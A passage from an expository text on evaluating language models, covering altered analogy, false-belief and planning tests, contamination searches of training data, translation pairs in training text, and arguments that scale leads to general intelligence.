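An altered test may simply be harder than the original. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, for example. Researchers therefore need to give people both versions. If people's scores fall as much as the model's, the drop isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

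### GPT-3 against students

The longest dispute over altered tests was about analogies. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared text-davinci-003, then the newest instruction-tuned GPT-3, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One of the four kinds of problem was the letter string, which Hofstadter had devised decades earlier to study how people make analogies. A string of letters changes in some way, and the solver has to change another string in the same way. The change might replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, remove a duplicate or sort the letters. In harder problems, the second string also differed in form, for example by running backwards.

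GPT-3 did better than the 57 students overall. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64%. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same problems.

Letter strings appear on some web pages, so GPT-3 might have seen them in training. To avoid this, Webb and colleagues invented digit matrices, a test in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 6 2 4, 2 4 6 and 4 6 with a blank, the answer is 2, because each row contains the same three digits. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, although the best student got every problem right. It also did well on word analogies, much as the original GPT-3 had on SAT questions.

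The students clearly outperformed GPT-3 on the fourth test, which involved choosing which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. GPT-3 also did worse on letter-string problems when the researchers wrote them as complete sentences.

In an informal test, GPT-3 read a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, then had to work out how to move gumballs between bowls with household objects. It correctly matched parts of the story to parts of the problem, but most of its solutions made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed the failure to poor physical reasoning rather than poor analogical reasoning. They later defended GPT models against critics with the same kind of argument, that the models lacked a skill other than analogy.

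### The same problem in a shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested the same GPT-3 model on letter-string problems that used a reordered alphabet, printed at the top of each problem. The new order begins with x y l k w b f z t n, has q a h v g m in the middle and ends with p d i c s e. The table shows one problem in the usual alphabet and one in the reordered alphabet.

| | Usual alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
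|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d becomes a b c e | b f z t becomes b f z n |
| Question | What does i j k l become? | What does p d i c become? |
| Rule | Replace the last letter with the next one | Replace the last letter with the next one |
| Answer | i j k m | p d i s |

In the shuffled alphabet, n comes straight after t, and s straight after c. A solver who used the usual alphabet would answer p d i d. One who copied the new letter from the example would answer p d i n.

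Hodel and West also made the steps between letters longer. In one such problem, q a h v becomes q a h m because m is two places after v in the unfamiliar alphabet, so k w b f becomes k w b t. With both changes, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a duplicate letter and sorting, where the question already contains every letter of the answer and GPT-3 didn't have to find a new one.

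Hodel and West gave the altered problems to 121 students at the University of Washington, who did about as well as on the originals. Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too. Hodel and West used the students' results only to check that the problems were fair. They did not think that scoring below people would prove that GPT-3 could not reason, since children score below adults and by that standard could not reason either.

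### How far people and models fall

Hodel and West used one shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell varied the amount of shuffling in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters. They also replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols. They extended this work in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which had 263 human participants for the letter-string problems.

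On the simplest letter-string problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's scores stayed roughly level across alphabets, while the models' scores fell, most with symbols. The averages may overstate the models' ability relative to people's, because symbols made up about 14% of the problems people attempted but only 2% of those the models attempted.

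The people in this study also beat the models on problems in the usual alphabet, which Webb's students had not done. GPT-3 scored about the same in both studies, so most of the difference came from the human participants. Lewis and Mitchell recruited people online and told them they would be paid only if they passed an attention check, whereas Webb's students took part for course credit. Whether GPT-3 "beats people" can therefore depend on who the people are and how hard they try. Comparing each group's scores on the two versions is safer, because the same people take both.

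Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. One version replaced the digits with other symbols, and the other moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random cell. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 by then, so Lewis and Mitchell tested its successors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Original | Symbols for digits | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
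| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

The models could solve the problems without familiar digits, which counts against the idea that they were recalling number patterns from the web. But they needed the blank to be at the end, where the answer is simply the next piece of text. To fill a blank in the middle, a model has to use the text after it as well as the text before it. GPT-4 correctly gave the blank's position in all nine tests of this, so it had not misread the layout.

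The story problems had a similar weakness. GPT-4 chose the right story in 18 of 18 cases when that story came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct stories so that they no longer matched the original story sentence by sentence, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance.

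### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered another explanation for the failures. To solve a letter-string problem in a shuffled alphabet, they argued, a model has to count to find each letter's position in the list, and language models were known to count badly. A model that could reason by analogy might therefore still get the wrong answer.

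They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. They did not tell it to use code or mention that positions mattered. On the problem with q a h v, GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the positions and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 (counting from zero). It concluded that the last letter moves two places, and ran more code to get k w b t.

GPT-4 did about as well as people on the shuffled alphabet when it could write and run code. In the published version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reported that GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code. The code-writing set-up scored 22.5% when they told it not to use code, so the improvement came from running code rather than another difference between the set-ups. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step helped, but it still scored well below people.

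One group of failures also supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed nine of ten problems that required extending a string by a letter two places further on. In those nine, it treated the gap as one place without using code to measure it. It got the tenth right after measuring the gap with code.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the success. Hodel and West had published their problems before GPT-4's training data ended, but GPT-4 did almost as well with a new shuffled alphabet. About 38% of its remaining errors followed a valid alternative rule. In one sorting problem, for example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet but also swaps the second and fourth. GPT-4 could reasonably apply the swap to the next string, even though the marking scheme required sorting. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study, the share of such errors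 was 39% for people, 22% for GPT-4 without code and 6% for GPT-3.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that the problems do not require counting. To continue p d i c, a solver needs to know only that s comes after c, not that c is the 24th letter. They had also tested this skill separately. GPT-4 correctly named the next letter in an altered alphabet every time, even for letters that had moved, and the previous letter 97% of the time. They added that code helped less with sorting and with repairing a sequence, and that turning letters into numbers defeated the purpose of a test designed to avoid arithmetic.

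Webb and colleagues ran their own test, asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The true gaps ranged from −2 to 2, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five whole numbers in that range.

These results can both be right, because the two sides tested different skills. Finding the next letter takes one look at the list, while measuring a gap requires counting positions. Poor counting is therefore a good explanation for failures on Hodel and West's two-place problems but a weak one for failures on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, many of which needed only a neighbouring letter. GPT-4 could name that letter when asked directly but often did not use it correctly in an analogy.

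No one repeated the code experiment with GPT-3. The reply shows that GPT-4 could handle these analogies with help, but the original claim was about a 2022 model working without it.

### Newer models on analogies

Recent models have much less trouble counting. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered letter-counting questions correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning first and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. If poor counting held GPT-4 back, models like these should do far better on shuffled alphabets without running code.

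Reasoning models also do well on other analogy tests. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports scores of 83% to 91% on its analogy questions. Smaller models that answer immediately still have trouble with some letter strings. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two models on three-letter strings in the usual alphabet. With two examples in the prompt, both could usually replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. But when the rule was to replace the first letter with the previous letter of the alphabet, Google's Gemma got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

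A high score doesn't show which rule a model used. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI's o3-preview beat people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. They gave several models a simpler set of such puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. The best models often stated rules based on superficial features of the grids instead of the concept the puzzle was meant to test. Such a rule can give the right answer on one puzzle but fail on a slightly different one.

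Researchers can also look inside models whose parameters are public. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three groups of attention heads that work in sequence in such models. The first group represents each token by its role in a pattern, such as "same as the first item". The second predicts which role comes next, and the third finds the token that fills it. Such a mechanism would work with tokens that had never appeared in that pattern during training, so it is evidence that those models have a general method, though not that GPT-3 had one.

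### False belief

Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. LaMDA answered one such story, in which Bob secretly moves Alice's glasses. These stories are common in textbooks and articles, so a language model can easily learn them.

In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that GPT-3 scored only 60% on a set of stories about who knows where an object is, well below people. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reached a much more favourable conclusion in the first version of his paper, from February 2023, which compared models by release date. Models published before 2022 solved almost none of his false-belief tasks. The GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70%, and text-davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 93%, about as many as nine-year-old children. Kosinski suggested that the ability might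 have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. The later models also had more instruction tuning, so his comparison could not show what caused the improvement.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and text-davinci-003 still predicted that Sam would believe it was full of chocolate. The model gave the same kind of answer when Sam could not read the label, when a trusted friend had told her what was in the bag, and even when she had filled it with popcorn herself.

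Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A model that has learned only that people in such stories believe the label would pass every original version and fail every altered one. The answers from text-davinci-003 fit that pattern, but Ullman tried only a handful of variants and did not give them to people. The transparent bag also requires some knowledge of physical objects, so failing that variant alone might not show much about a model's ability to reason about beliefs. The trusted friend is a better test, because the only new fact is what someone told Sam.

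Kosinski's published version, from 2024, used a stricter design that addressed part of this objection. He wrote 40 new tasks, each with a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed copies of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight stories right. Under this design, text-davinci-003 passed only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 passed 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

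Part of the drop from 93% to 20% comes from the scoring. A model with an independent 82% chance of getting each story right will get all eight right about 20% of the time. The controls still matter, because a model that always answers according to the label can no longer pass. But the children in those earlier studies had not taken the eight-story version, so the comparison with six-year-olds is only approximate.

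In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues described a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing that they are mouldy. Most models could say that the shopper did not know, but they often failed to predict that she would pay for the crisps. Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman concluded in a 2025 review that the evidence was still mixed. They thought researchers disagreed partly because some wanted models to give the same answers as people and others wanted them to reach those answers in the same way.

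### Planning

Planning tests have an advantage over analogies and stories because a computer can check whether a plan works. In *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (2022), Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues used a classic block-stacking problem. The solver can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If a red block is on a blue one and the goal is to reverse them, the plan has four actions: lift the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one.

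GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version of it solved only a few per cent of these problems. Of 50 people given one problem each, 39 produced a valid plan. The models already did far worse than people on the original test, so there was little success to re-examine with an altered one.

Renaming the actions became more informative once GPT-4 could solve some of the problems. The researchers kept every rule but replaced the actions' names with unrelated words. Picking up a block became "attack", lifting one off another became "feast", putting one down became "succumb" and stacking became "overcome". The plan for the red and blue blocks became feast, succumb, attack, overcome. GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems and about 4% of the renamed ones. A conventional planning program solves both equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

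Besides removing familiar cues, the new words might have misled the models, because a word like "attack" has a meaning of its own. People might find the renamed rules confusing too, but the human test used only the ordinary version. In a later experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved about 98% of the ordinary problems, 53% of the renamed ones, and only 37% when the researchers used random strings of letters instead. Those strings have no misleading meanings, so misleading words cannot be the main reason for the drop in scores.

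By 2025 the gap had narrowed. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems as a strong conventional planner on a harder set of tasks. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all the language models, but by less than in earlier studies.

### What a fall in score means

A lower score on altered questions can mean that a model relied on familiar text, that the altered task is harder, or that it requires a second skill the model lacks. An experiment by Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, helps to separate these explanations. They gave 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models the same five kinds of short letter-string problem in the usual alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an ordered list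 of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Usual alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the usual alphabet and much worse with symbols. The children did not find the symbols any harder, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's drop.

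To check whether the models lacked a skill needed for the analogies, Stevenson and colleagues asked them which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly on this with symbols, so its drop in analogy performance may come from trouble working out positions in the list. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%. In a further test that used one rule at a time, all four models could repeat a symbol, which doesn't depend on the order of the list, but they had trouble moving back one place or forward two.

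Claude's results are the best evidence here that a model can have the separate skill and still fail to apply it in an unfamiliar setting, but they don't prove that it solved the ordinary problems by recall. The researchers limited answers to 10 tokens, so the models couldn't write out their working. Finding the rule and searching a new list may have been too much to do at once, even for a model that could do each separately. Running the same problems with and without written steps would test this.

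Difficulty better explains some other low scores. When Lewis and Mitchell used letter-string problems that required adapting the rule in one way, such as applying it to a longer string, people's average score fell from 75% to 36%, close to GPT-3's 33%. With three adaptations, people scored 26% and GPT-4 scored 20%, and neither did much worse in the altered alphabets than in the usual one. Without the human scores, researchers might have taken the models' low scores on these problems as proof that the models could not reason by analogy.

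## Searching the training data for the answers

Altered questions give only indirect evidence of recall, since a model can do worse on them for other reasons. If researchers have the training text, they can search it for the test questions, the answers or close equivalents. They call such overlap contamination, and it is common because developers collect training text from the web, where many test questions also appear.

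The usual method is to search the training text for every run of, say, eight consecutive words in a test question. Short runs cause false alarms by matching stock phrases, while long runs miss slightly reworded questions. For example, a search for runs of 13 words will miss a 20-word question if its tenth word has been changed. Searches for exact words also miss paraphrases, so newer checks add other methods. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions by looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings.

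### The checks on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Radford and colleagues checked how many eight-word sequences in common language-model test sets also appeared in GPT-2's training text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Between 1% and 6% did, depending on the test set, with an average of 3.2%. The test sets overlapped more with their own official training sets, where the average was 5.9%.

The effect on scores was small. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%. Of the 273 Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to, eight had genuine overlaps, and only one of these appeared in a context that gave away the answer.

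OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data before training the model. Its program searched for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test, then deleted each match and some of the text around it. A bug left many matches in long documents such as books, and by the time OpenAI found it, retraining the model would have cost too much.

Brown and colleagues therefore estimated afterwards how much the overlap had affected GPT-3's scores. They flagged every test question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with the training text, and scored GPT-3 on the remaining questions. On a quarter of the benchmarks, they flagged more than half of the questions. The table shows five of the results. Scores are out of 100, and the translation scores use a different version of BLEU from the one in the earlier table.

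| Test | All questions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| PIQA, on everyday physics | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| DROP, on reading comprehension | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| German-to-English translation | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 |

Most scores hardly changed when Brown and colleagues removed the flagged questions. They marked only the PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk to warn of possible contamination. They also dropped several tests, including four based on Wikipedia, because the training data contained nearly all of the tests' text.

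On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 3 points lower without the flagged questions. But a GPT-3 model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The flagged questions may simply have been easier, since some of their writers had copied from web pages. For Winograd, the researchers found 132 of the 273 questions in the training text, in a different format from the one they used in testing. The 4-point gap between flagged and unflagged questions could easily be due to chance, because only 109 questions were not flagged.

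DROP has a larger gap but shows less sign of a problem. Brown and colleagues flagged about 93% of its questions, but every match they inspected was with the passage, which the prompt supplies, and not with the question or answer. The matches for German translation were mostly fragments of news in one language, without the translation. A gap can therefore come from differences between the questions rather than from memorised answers. The lack of a gap does not rule out memorisation, because the flagged questions could be harder and memorisation could raise their scores to match the rest. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it unlikely to explain so many differences close to zero.

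### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Brown and colleagues also searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, in the forms "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". They found 17 of them (0.8%), and only 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 had solved about 1,600 of the addition problems, so it could have copied at most about 1% of its correct answers from text in these two forms.

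This makes large-scale copying unlikely, but the search would have missed sums in other forms, such as a column of figures or "456 + 123". It also didn't cover two-digit addition, on which GPT-3 scored 100%. There are only 10,000 such problems, so a much larger share of them may have been in the training text.

The search also does not show that GPT-3 learned to add without examples. The researchers drew their problems at random from a million possible ones, so finding 17 of 2,000 in the training text suggests that it contained about 8,500 of the million. That is far too few to supply most of the answers, but it could be enough to help a model learn a method for adding.

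OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training text, so Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J, whose training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, then asked GPT-J to add it to, or multiply it by, numbers from 1 to 50. They measured the effect of frequency as a gap:

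gap = accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least common 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Its accuracy was over 20 points higher when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with both. They also criticised OpenAI's search for whole problems because it could not detect an effect of single numbers.

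Frequency may not cause the whole gap. Numbers such as 10 and 20 are common in text, but they are also easier to multiply, even for people. Razeghi and colleagues said they were not making a causal claim and might not have ruled out other differences between the numbers. A stronger test would be to train models on versions of the same text that differ in how often some numbers appear.

On one task, converting decades to years, GPT-J did equally well on common and rare numbers. With eight examples in the prompt, it got 99.6% right. The task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, and GPT-J apparently learned to apply this rule to any number, but its multiplication was much less general.

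The same may be true of GPT-3. Its accuracy could not have differed between common and rare numbers on two-digit addition, where its score was perfect, but it could have on two-digit multiplication, where it scored 29.2%.

GPT-J scored much higher on addition than the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, which is slightly larger but scored only 11.9% on two-digit problems. GPT-J's problems were somewhat easier, since the second number was never above 50, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The training text probably explains much of it. If so, the size at which a model learns to add depends heavily on what developers train it on.

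### Translations in the training text

Translation is a better case for studying what a model learns from its training text, because researchers have both searched for translations and retrained models without them. GPT-2's training text contained little French, but some of it came with an English translation. One news story quotes a politician's post in French and adds what it "translates as" in English. In another passage, someone who hates the word "perfume" says it sounds better in French, as "parfum". Radford and colleagues printed six such examples but did not count how many the training text contained.

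In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that, as with GPT-2, supposedly English training collections contain a good deal of text in other languages. Even at less than 1% of the total, this text can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. Models tended to do better in languages with more text in their training data.

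Google researchers Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched PaLM's training text for English alongside any of 44 other languages (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023). A program first labelled the language of each token, to find passages with a stretch of English and a stretch of another language. A second program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers counted two sentences as translations of each other if their numbers were close enough.

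They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs. About 1.4% of the passages contained two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one translated pair. Both figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only pairs with English and could not detect translated words or phrases within a sentence.

The pairs were of good quality. Briakou and colleagues used 3.3 million of the French-English pairs to train a conventional translation system, which scored 37.3 BLEU. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

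The pairs also led to better prompts. Researchers usually introduced a translation with the English name of the language, such as "French:", but PaLM's training text also contained many translations introduced by "Français:". Using the language's own name raised PaLM's zero-shot scores for translation out of English by about 14 points on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences, mainly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the change made no difference.

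To find out how much the pairs mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. They replaced the passages that contained translations, about 0.5% of the training examples, with other text in two languages. The table shows the average BLEU score for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian.

| Model and prompt | Translations kept | Translations removed |
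|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, no examples | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, five examples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, no examples | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, five examples | 30.4 | 27.4 |

Removing the translations hurt the smaller model much more than the larger one. When the researchers replaced all the non-English text they had detected, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored 17.3 with no examples in the prompt. It could translate this well only for languages written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that it used words similar to English ones, foreign text that the filter had missed, or both. The filters were imperfect in every experiment, so none of these models was trained entirely without translations. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on the full PaLM, and two model sizes are too few to predict what the result would have been.

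Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total, lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU.

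They then put back only the documents that contained translations, such as dictionaries and theses with summaries in two languages. These made up about 0.3% of the text and raised the score to 20.2. Documents that mixed languages without containing translations were five times as common, but putting them back raised the score only to 12.4.

Other abilities that involve two languages barely depended on the mixed documents. Without them, scores for answering questions across languages fell by about 10%, and scores for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. When translating, models trained without mixed documents usually kept the gist of a sentence but lost details. For example, one translated "his kids" into German as "his family". Shao and colleagues concluded that models can learn to connect the meanings of sentences across languages from separate texts in each language, but need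 translations to match individual words.

The order of the training data can also matter. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) trained one model on translations first and then on other text. The model learned to translate between English and Chinese but lost the ability completely after the translations ended. Ordinary web text has translations scattered throughout, which may help models retain the ability.

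### Is it still emergent?

PaLM's translation ability is still "emergent" in the first sense, that nobody deliberately built it in. Google did not collect the 30 million pairs to teach PaLM to translate, and probably did not know how many there were. But the ability is much less mysterious than if PaLM had learned only from separate texts in each language. The full French-English dataset that Briakou and colleagues used as a benchmark has about 41 million pairs, and PaLM had accidentally trained on a comparable number, though spread over 44 languages.

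Under the second meaning, an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, regardless of its source. The training text can still affect how sudden the improvement looks. In Briakou and colleagues' experiment, the zero-shot score roughly doubled between the smaller and larger models (from 12.5 to 24.0) when the training text included translations, but more than quadrupled (from 5.1 to 22.2) when it did not. Removing examples of a task can make an ability look more emergent in this sense, because small models seem to need the examples more.

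### Planting test sentences on purpose

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, deliberately contaminated models to measure the effect of training on the test itself, as distinct from training on translations in general. They first removed about 10% of the test sentences because these already appeared in the training text. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, made copies of each partly trained model, and continued training the copies with test sentences from a 2023 translation competition mixed in.

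When the planted text included both a sentence and its translation, scores rose by up to 30 BLEU in the larger model and about 9 in the smaller one. Planting only one side had a small and inconsistent effect. This supports Brown and colleagues' decision not to mark GPT-3's German results with an asterisk, since the matches they inspected were one-sided. The support is indirect because GPT-3 is much larger than either of these models.

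The models might also have scored higher because they had become better translators, since the test sentences are good training examples. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on sentences from the 2024 competition, which were not in the training text. When both the source sentences and their translations had been planted, the average gain on the contaminated test was up to 26 BLEU larger than the gain on the clean one, so most of the improvement was recall.

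Recall also depended on when the models saw the test sentences. Planting them early in training produced a large jump in scores that faded as training continued, while spreading them throughout had the most lasting effect. For Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had kept out of the rest of the training text, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU even after training on 100 copies of the test. The models apparently needed some knowledge of a language before they could memorise translations from it.

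The larger model gained about 2.5 times as much from contamination on average as the smaller one, so a contaminated test can make ability seem to grow faster with model size than it really does. The researchers used only one starting point and one order of training text, and did not test whether the trend continues above 8 billion parameters.

### Tests newer than the training text

Researchers who cannot search a company's training text can still use dates, because a model cannot have trained on a test that did not exist when its developers collected the text. Li and Flanigan (2024) used this method in *Task Contamination* to look for a broader problem than leaked test questions. They argued that if the training text contains any examples of a task, a later test of that task is not really zero-shot or few-shot.

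Researchers tested 12 models on 16 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They compared each score with a baseline that always gives the most common label. Models were much more likely to beat this baseline on datasets released before their training text was collected than on those released later. From the newer datasets, the researchers excluded any for which a model could write examples of the task on request, since this might mean that it had trained on some. In the remaining 51 combinations of model and dataset, only one score was significantly above the baseline.

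Greater difficulty in the newer datasets is an unlikely explanation. Li and Flanigan had removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, and found that conventional fine-tuned models did about as well on the newer datasets as on the older ones. However, a task can be easy to learn by fine-tuning and still hard to do from a prompt.

The result of one in 51 is weaker evidence against GPT-3 than it seems. The dates in the paper imply that only seven of the 51 combinations involve text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-3.5-turbo, the newest OpenAI models in the study. Most of the others involve the original GPT-3 or public models, and the public models stayed close to the baseline on older datasets too. The public models may therefore have failed on the newer datasets because they were weak rather than because there was no contamination.

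Instruction tuning is the most serious confound. OpenAI's later models had more of it, which might explain why they did much better than the original GPT-3. Li and Flanigan replied that text-davinci-002 outscored text-davinci-001 on datasets from before 2021 but did worse on newer ones, whereas a general benefit from instruction tuning should have raised scores on both.

This is a good argument against a purely general improvement. But the two explanations overlap, because instruction tuning can include examples of well-known tasks. That would count as contamination under Li and Flanigan's definition, even if no test answers had leaked. The two models also differed in their underlying training text, so comparing them cannot isolate either cause.

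Instruction tuning also complicates asking a model for examples. A base model may fail to write them because it does not follow instructions, and a capable tuned model may invent a suitable example without having trained on one. The researchers did not require the examples to match real ones.

Researchers could search the instruction data directly for two public models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both tuned versions of LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of a film-review task, on which Alpaca beat LLaMA by 14.6 points. But its largest gain, 24.2 points, was on a task for which they found no examples. Task examples may well have helped, but instruction tuning could also raise scores without them.

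### Copying, learning from examples and generalising

Suppose a model answers that 23 × 18 is 414. If its training text included this problem and its answer, the model may have copied the answer. If the text included only other multiplication problems, the model may have learned a method from those examples. The model has generalised further if the method also works on problems unlike those in the text, such as multiplication in base 9.

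Each possibility needs a different test. New questions of the same kind can rule out copying, as the 2024 translation sentences did. Removing examples of the task from the training data and retraining the model shows how much it depends on them. Altered questions, such as analogies in a shuffled alphabet, test how far the model's method extends.

On this evidence, copying explains little of GPT-3's success at three-digit addition. It is also unlikely to explain translation by models whose training data included translations but not the test sentences. Such a model still has to generalise to new sentences, as conventional translation systems do after training on millions of pairs. Learning from examples in this way is a real ability, but a model that scores well with five examples in the prompt may have trained on millions more, so its few-shot score does not show that it can learn a new task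 from five.

In retraining experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, some translation ability remained when researchers removed most of the translation examples from the training data. Nobody has published such an experiment at the size of GPT-3 or PaLM, where a single training run would be far more expensive.

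## From performance to progress: how sceptics and advocates argue

People drew two conclusions from abilities such as translation, arithmetic and explaining jokes, namely that the models understood language and that the field was advancing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Neither conclusion implies the other. A model could understand simple sentences without being a step towards AGI, and a later model could do most intellectual work without understanding anything in the sense that some philosophers and linguists require.

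### The argument from scale

Advocates of larger models usually argued along these lines:

1. Nobody programmed abilities such as translation into the models.
2. The abilities improved as developers made the models larger.
3. Still larger models will therefore gain further abilities, and eventually general intelligence.

In *Scaling hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern defended a strong version of that hypothesis, arguing that neural networks will become ever more intelligent as computing power lets developers run them at the necessary scale. Gwern pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec and others had extrapolated the growth of computing power decades earlier and estimated that the first "sub-human systems" would appear in the 2020s.

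The fact that nobody programmed the abilities matters because a skill that engineers build by hand is little evidence of what the next model will learn unaided. One objection is that the training text often contained examples of the task. PaLM's, for instance, included 30 million translated sentence pairs. Advocates can reply that the web contains accidental lessons in many subjects, so text predictors should pick up other skills in the same way. This reply is convincing for skills that people often demonstrate in writing, but it gives less reason to expect skills that rarely appear in text, some of which general intelligence would presumably need.

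It is also unclear whether size caused the improvement, because developers often changed the training text or added instruction tuning when they made models larger. The best evidence that it did comes from the eight GPT-3 models, which OpenAI trained on the same mixture of text. Their scores rose with size on tests from translation to addition. Scores on other tests stayed flat, and the Word in Context test showed how hard it was to predict which would rise later.

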